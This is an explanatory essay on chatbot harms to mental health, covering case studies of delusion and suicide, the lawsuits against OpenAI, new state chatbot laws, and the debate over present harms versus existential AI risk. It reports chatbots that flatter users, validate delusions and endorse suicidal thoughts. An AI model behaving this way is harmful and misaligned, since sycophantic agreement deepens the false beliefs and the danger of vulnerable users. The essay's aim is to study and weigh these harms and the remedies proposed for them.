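The most detailed published case is in *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the chat logs and found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged the belief, and had reassured her with the words "You're not crazy". She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she stopped the medication, continued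 to use chatbots intensively and became ill again.

The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, but weaker evidence that it started the illness. The woman had also been sleeping very little and taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. Before her relapse, she had also restarted the stimulants, so her doctors could not isolate the chatbot's effect even though they had every message.

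Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for such cases more systematically in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026). They searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients (about 0.07%) whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions were the most common problem. The percentage isn't a reliable estimate of the rate of harm. Most clinicians had no reason to ask about chatbots, so the search must have missed cases, and some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without using one.

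Case reports are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, because doctors publish striking cases and nobody knows how many similar people used a chatbot without trouble. Many cases will also be coincidental. *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019) estimates about 27 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At that rate, more than 200,000 of them would develop psychosis in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have talked to ChatGPT as they became ill.

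### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

People normally test a strange idea by telling someone. If a friend agrees, that is some evidence for the idea, because the friend would probably have objected to nonsense. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement is much weaker evidence, but a user may not realise this.

The earlier form of Bayes' rule illustrates the difference. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. He assumes the chatbot would agree with 95% of true ideas and only 20% of false ones, as a sensible friend might. Each agreement then multiplies his odds by 95/20, or 4.75, and after five agreements he is 96% sure. If the chatbot actually agrees with 80% of false ideas, each agreement should multiply his odds by only about 1.19, and after five he should be 2.3% sure. Even that is too high, because replies in the same conversation are not independent.

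Long conversations make this worse because the model's input includes the earlier messages. Once it has written several messages treating the neighbours as spies, another in the same vein is the most natural continuation. If the app stores notes, the same premise can enter the next conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which the user's belief shapes the replies and the replies strengthen the belief. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

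Isolation and lack of sleep could speed up the loop. Someone who talks to a chatbot through the night doesn't hear family or colleagues disagree, and sleep loss is a risk factor for mania. This account is plausible and fits the published logs, but researchers cannot ethically test it by trying to induce delusions in volunteers.

### What OpenAI's figures can show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups could overlap. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

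If ChatGPT answered 1% of those 1.2 million people badly, 12,000 people would get a bad answer every week. The figures show that a company can look for these conversations, which makes it harder to argue that such cases are unforeseeable.

But they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In American surveys, about 5% of adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who were already in danger. The 0.15% figure is compatible with ChatGPT preventing suicides or contributing to them. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people become suicidal without it.

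The count is also uncertain. If the software wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 users who showed no such signs, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.15%. But the software cannot detect people who never mention their plans. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly number, since many of the same people will appear in several weeks.

A newer study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used software to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Roughly one in 1,300, or 0.08%, had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a theory of persecution. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.07% in the Danish records is a coincidence, because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted users and the Danish study counted psychiatric patients. Anthropic's category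 also includes false beliefs in people who are not ill.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably. Training a chatbot on such ratings could therefore reward the replies most likely to entrench a delusion.

### How well do chatbots respond in a crisis?

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. Clinicians rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions rated most dangerous and reliably answered those rated safest. The chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. The researchers asked each question separately, so they did not test how a chatbot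 behaves after weeks of intimate conversation.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Au Yeung and colleagues, tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios in which a user's delusion grows over 12 messages. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about a third of the messages where one was appropriate. Developers have since replaced those models.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that training can quickly improve a chatbot's responses. After consulting more than 170 clinicians, the company updated GPT-5 in October 2025 and tested it on conversations chosen to be difficult.

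| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and graded the answers. Clinicians who reviewed replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any score depends partly on whose judgement the grader follows. The improvement from 27% to 92% is too large for this disagreement to explain, and is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed on these tests. No test of replies can show whether fewer people came to harm.

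### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The private suits against OpenAI rely mainly on product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by dangerous products. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and harmed users by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts.

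A defective design claim alleges that a company could have made its product safer. In California, a plaintiff can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. For a chatbot, the safer alternative might be a version that stops a role-play when a user mentions suicide, or that doesn't carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. The plaintiff must also persuade the court that a chatbot is a product rather than a service or a form of speech. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway allowed the design claims to proceed where they concerned the app itself and not the ideas its characters expressed.

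To win a claim of failure to warn, a plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, and that a proper warning would probably have prevented the harm. OpenAI's remark about long conversations could help plaintiffs whose relatives died after the company made it, and internal documents could help those whose relatives died earlier. But a company can argue that a teenager in despair would have ignored a warning.

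Both claims require proof of causation, which is the hardest part of a suicide case. The plaintiff must show that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, even when depression, bullying or other causes also played a part. Chat logs make this easier to prove than in a case about a television programme or a song, because they record what the person wrote immediately before and after each reply.

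In January 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped the California cases, including the Raines', into one proceeding in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review counts 12. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the cases arose from GPT-4o and came from four counties. One judge can now manage the shared evidence and legal questions before trial, but the claims remain separate, so each family still has to prove its own.

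The number of cases keeps growing. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced new suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

### Why states are suing over safety claims

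On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida was the first state to sue, in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September.

The eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They point to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, to guardrails that users can easily get around, and to a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say OpenAI did not keep. They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company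 set out to make users dependent. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

This approach avoids much of the difficulty over causation. Under consumer protection law, a state usually has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state could therefore win even if the Raines lost. But winning would establish only that OpenAI had misdescribed its product, and OpenAI could respond by changing its advertising. So the states also want changes to ChatGPT itself, along with penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

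OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections lead the industry but that no system can be perfect. It cited parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger guardrails that it introduced in August. It also said AI policy should cover the whole industry, not just one company. That is a reasonable objection to being singled out, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI's own statements were false.

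### What the new laws require

Lawsuits come after an injury, so states have also tried to prevent injuries by regulating companion chatbots. Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is not human. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. For users they know are minors, operators must provide a reminder every three hours to take a break, and protection from sexually explicit material. An injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

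The three-hour reminder would rarely reach a typical user, since people using text in the MIT and OpenAI trial chatted for less than five minutes a day. It might interrupt the very long sessions that appear in reports of delusions, but a one-sentence message is a weak response to somebody who has not slept for two days. Disclosure alone also does little. When Setzer was using Character.AI, it already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

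California went much further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It replaces the earlier law's rules for minors, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must turn off long-term memory and push notifications for children by default.

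Operators must also take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children from family and friends, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Independent auditors will report to the state's attorney general on whether operators comply. Families can sue over harmful outputs, missing default protections and failures in a crisis.

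Accounts of the crisis rule differ. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong, who describe the rule in more detail, say that an operator that judges the threat credible and imminent must either tell a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The difference would matter greatly to a teenager who is afraid of a parent.

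The same package of 13 laws includes a temporary ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) mentions AI-enabled plush toys that explained how to light matches and where to find knives.

New York prohibits particular chatbot behaviour, whereas California makes companies study their products and manage the risks. New York's 2025 law already requires disclosure and a crisis protocol for users of all ages. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or has an actual relationship with them, and it may not flatter them or encourage secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The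 attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to shut a chatbot down.

Washington and Oregon passed their own laws in 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares them with the other laws and with the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Disclosure that it is AI | Crisis protocol | Rules for minors | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Where users could be misled | Yes | Break reminders, no sexually explicit material (until Adam's Law replaces them) | Injured people |
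| California, Adam's Law | Keeps the SB 243 rule | Adds parental notice or direct crisis-line access | Age checks, default limits, risk assessments, audits | Families and the attorney general |
| New York, 2025 | To all users, repeated every three hours | Yes | None specific | Attorney general |
| New York, 2026 | Bans posing as human to minors | Bans encouraging self-harm | Age checks and 12 banned features | Attorney general |
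| Washington | To all users, repeated more often for minors | Yes | Limits on sexual content and manipulation | Injured people and the attorney general |
| Oregon | Where users could be misled | Yes | Limits on sexual content and manipulation | Injured people |
| EU AI Act | Unless it is obvious | No | Bans exploiting a child's vulnerability to cause significant harm | Regulators |

The AI Act has no rule on suicide because it applies to far more than companion chatbots. Europeans may soon have another remedy under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product and lets people claim for medically recognised psychological harm. That removes an obstacle that American plaintiffs face, although a European family would still have to show that a defect caused the harm.

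Congress has not passed an equivalent. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Levy reported a year later that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

### Age checks, speech and lonely teenagers

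A rule that protects only minors requires companies to find out which users are minors, so adults lose some privacy too. California limits this loss for apps by having a phone's operating system collect the user's age once and share only which of four age brackets the user is in. Chatbots on the web may not receive this information. In those cases, California's proposed rules would allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods that confirm someone's age group without revealing anything else, but would not accept a user's unsupported word. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that does not need government identification, and to delete the data after the check.

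These protections reduce the risk of a leak, but age checks would still misclassify some users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors and a facial check is right 95% of the time for both minors and adults. It would restrict 95 minors and miss five, but it would also restrict 45 adults, about a third of everyone restricted. Those adults would have to prove their age some other way or accept a chatbot designed for children. A company could avoid age checks by applying the children's rules to everyone, but that would take romantic companions away from adults who want them.

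The free-speech objection is strongest against New York. A law that forbids a chatbot to express opinions about itself or to flatter a child regulates what the chatbot may output, and the boundaries are vague. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Praise for a good essay, for example, might count as flattery. Companies unsure of the boundary may make their chatbots cold or exclude children.

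One reply is that a chatbot's output may not deserve the same protection as a person's speech. In 2025, Judge Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage of Garcia's case, but the case settled before a higher court reviewed the question. A safer reply, for some provisions of California's law, is that notifications, time limits and stored memories are product functions, which a state can restrict without judging what a chatbot may say. This reply does not cover the law's rules on flattery and manipulation.

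Restrictions could also deprive isolated teenagers of support. Wiener cites a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers found talking to an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Some teenagers may have nobody else to tell about abuse at home or their sexuality, and may stop confiding if they think the app will inform their parents. Companies could partly address this by linking a child directly to a crisis line when a parent may be the danger.

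Supporters of Adam's Law can also argue that it changes how chatbots treat children without a ban. OpenAI, which backed it, said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". This argument is more convincing for a teenager who wants advice than for one attached to a character, because the law discourages romance and turns off long-term memory by default. In the loneliness trials, warmer chatbots produced more attachment but no clear lasting benefit, which suggests that attached teenagers may not lose much. However, the largest trial tested adults, and none focused on teenagers with nobody to talk to.

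There is not yet good evidence that the laws prevent deaths or delusions. From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but a rise in referrals could mean better detection, more distress or more false alarms. Comparing suicide rates between states will be difficult because teenage suicides are rare and have many causes. Companies may also change a chatbot nationwide when one large state requires it, leaving researchers with no unaffected states for comparison.

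## Does attention to these harms compete with attention to existential risk?

Reading about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about the harms AI is already causing. It is less clear whether the two causes compete for money, researchers and laws. Philanthropists appear to spend much more on catastrophic risk, while American states pass many more laws about chatbots than about catastrophic risk, but neither imbalance shows that one cause took anything from the other.

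### Two charges of distraction

Critics of extinction talk say it draws money, press coverage and legislation away from people whom AI has already harmed. Hanna and Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat comes from existing problems such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk", according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which asks why people should not care about both present harms and extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists similar objections from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and from Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta.

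Some critics suspect the companies' motives. An opinion piece in Undark points out that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI developers far less than fixing present harms. Bender still holds this view, and told the BBC in May 2026 that such warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)). Swoboda and colleagues reply that such warnings would be a risky strategy for the companies, because frightened politicians tend to regulate more. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Clegg also doesn't fit the critics' theory well, because he was an AI company executive who wanted less talk of extinction.

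Even sincere warnings about existential risk could crowd out other subjects, because a legislature has limited committee time and a newspaper has one front page. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the feared result "deferred justice", in which people suffering now must wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers.

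The reverse charge is that visible but limited harms use up the political time needed to prepare for catastrophe. Current harms already have identifiable victims, such as a teenager who has died, whereas a catastrophe would have none until it was too late to prevent. The physicist Max Tegmark, asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both remarks, which appear in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), rank the risks without showing that work on one hinders work on the other. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes a more practical complaint in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. He is glad that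 politicians care about child safety, but worries that they will create a patchwork of laws that each target a different risk.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people can picture a catastrophe more easily than damage that builds up through daily use. A suicide can lead to a lawsuit and a new law, but a gradual loss of trust in video may get little attention from people focused on either present harms or existential risk.

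### What headlines do to concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first charge in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people online, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

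The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurred (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

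Only the two increases for existential harm and the 0.18-point increase remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The one sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed significance after the same correction. It did not recur in June's larger sample, where the results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In June, people in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

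Ratings are weak evidence about budgets or laws. A participant can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both. Participants also saw five headlines once, rather than years of coverage, and probably few of them were funders or legislators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether it happens in funding and regulation.

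### Money, papers and laws

The funding gap is large. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million. Ten foundations concerned with AI's effects on work, democracy, education and culture have together pledged $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year (MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). Their first joint grants included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

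These figures are incomplete for both causes, and a gap between them does not show that one took money from the other. Whether it did depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune, and about half of its 2026 giving will go to global health charities (The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*). If it gave less to AI safety, those charities might benefit more than people harmed by deepfakes would.

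Research on AI safety has also grown without obviously displacing research on AI ethics. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, but the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew. At the seven conferences that do not specialise in ethics, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Ethics research might also have grown faster if safety had not become so popular.

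The safety papers mainly covered how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with topics related to catastrophe: biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or keeping control of models. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. So the growth of safety research has done little directly for people harmed by AI today, but it has also produced few papers on the disasters that critics say the field dwells on.

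American state legislatures are giving present harms more attention than existential risk. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots or similar products. Only Illinois was close to passing a law on frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. This fits the charge that attention to present harms draws attention away from existential risk. But California and New York led on both subjects in 2025, when each passed a companion chatbot law and a law requiring frontier developers to assess critical risks.

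Federal politics may also explain what happened next. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws but exempted those on child safety, which made chatbots a safer subject for state legislators. Brennen also describes a near-total collapse of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. Few states were legislating on catastrophic risk that year, so talk of extinction is unlikely to be why those protections lost support.

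### Which should come first?

Even if the two causes compete for attention, that is a problem only if the one that deserves less gets more. The case for putting extinction first is based on expected lives saved, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by how much a given effort would reduce the probability of extinction. For example, a foundation with $10 million might have to choose between chatbot safety work that would save 100 lives and work that would make extinction slightly less likely in a world of 8 billion people.

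| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Also counting a trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | about 10 |

Work to prevent extinction saves more than 100 expected lives in the top row and fewer in the bottom row, whether or not future people count. In the middle row, it saves more than 100 only if future people count.

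The row depends on how likely extinction is and how much the money would reduce that chance. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. If the overall chance were 5% and the $10 million cut it by one part in 50,000, the chance would fall by 1 in 1 million. If the chance were 0.05%, the same proportional cut would lower it by only 1 in 100 million, and someone who counts only living people should choose chatbot safety. A person can therefore reject every claim about future generations and still put extinction first, if they think it is likely enough and that the money would help.

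Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance to handle a superintelligent system correctly, whereas a state can amend a bad chatbot law. That is a reason to prepare early, but not evidence that any particular preparation would work.

One reply is that nobody can check a figure such as one part in 50,000, while researchers can measure present harms and drop remedies that fail. This advantage is real but smaller than it sounds, because researchers can be certain that people are being harmed without knowing whether a remedy works. There is no good evidence yet that chatbot laws prevent deaths, and the 100 lives in the example are also a guess.

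One objection to making this calculation at all is that justice requires a company to provide a remedy to anyone its product has injured, even if the money could save more lives elsewhere. Silva goes further, arguing that the field calls some harms "catastrophe" and others "bias" based on who suffers them rather than how severe they are. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Preventing extinction would protect Black people too, but that wouldn't address the complaint that they have little say over which dangers count as urgent.

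### Could present harms add up to an existential one?

Attention to present harms may compete less with attention to existential risk if those harms can themselves lead to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" account, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, after years of deepfakes, surveillance and mass unemployment. AI-driven cyberattacks black out power grids on three continents, and markets crash. Disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

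Good evidence supports the first step, in which AI causes many local harms. Next, those harms must spread between economic, political and military systems and make one another worse. Kasirzadeh cites chain reactions in power grids and financial markets. These show that failures can spread this way, but not that distrust or loneliness does. The damage must then pass a threshold beyond which society cannot repair itself, and nobody has measured such a threshold.

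Finally, the collapse must be permanent. Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. This explains how a crisis spreads but doesn't explain why recovery would be impossible, and societies recovered from much of the disruption COVID-19 caused.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who notice the damage and resist. The German readers who turned to a newspaper they trusted after failing an AI quiz are a small example of such resistance, and the new chatbot laws are a larger one. Jedlička makes the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over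 their roles. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries but assumes that society's ability to recover declines over time. Neither side has shown empirically whether it does.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), that present harms can worsen other dangers, such as a pandemic or a war, even if AI does not itself cause a collapse. For example, generated content might leave the public less able to agree on evidence, so that governments respond badly to a disaster that a better-informed society would have survived. People struggle to recognise fakes and sometimes dismiss real recordings, but nobody has shown that generated content has turned a recoverable disaster into a permanent loss.

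Even a weak link of this kind could matter to someone whose priority is preventing extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that could end civilisation, and that public confusion raises the chance of failing to recover by one percentage point, from 10% to 11%. The confusion then adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall risk. A programme that removed one hundredth of the confusion would reduce the risk by 1 in 1 million, enough to reach the top row of the table. But the rise from 10% to 11% is invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leave such estimates to future research.

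### Would the same measures help with both?

Some measures could reduce both kinds of risk, including outside audits, incident reporting, liability and testing before release. Danny Weiss of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats, which must be tested, and told Transformer that testing AI products would bring benefits beyond child safety. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah have combined catastrophic risk and child safety, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*.

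Child safety may also win support for wider regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats AI catastrophe as important but argues that appeals to the public should not open with extinction. If that is right, attention to present harms could help the campaign against catastrophe.

A single measure may cover one kind of harm and miss the other. The Illinois frontier bill would require outside audits from 2028 (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026)). An auditor can check whether a model gives dangerous technical help by asking it technical questions, but may need weeks of conversation to find out whether it encourages delusions. A chatbot could also meet every standard in its developer's own safety framework and still harm a lonely teenager, because these frameworks, as Silva notes, concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

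An incident-reporting law that counts only critical failures as incidents will miss harms that accumulate without any single serious event. Counting every troubling conversation could overwhelm regulators with reports, as happened to the maintainers of curl.

Liability works best for harms of intermediate size, such as the deaths in the chatbot lawsuits, where a family can identify both a victim and a company. Nobody would be left to file a lawsuit after human extinction, and low-quality generated content harms most people too little to justify one. Still, a company that expects to pay for small accidents may take precautions that also prevent large ones.

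In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht argues that narrow rules for children mainly let companies shift blame to the child who got around an age limit or the parent who allowed it. Brundage would prefer federal rules on transparency and audits that cover frontier companies' safety practices in general, including how they handle risks to children. Auditors would still need different tests for a chatbot that flatters a delusional user and a model that helps someone build a weapon.
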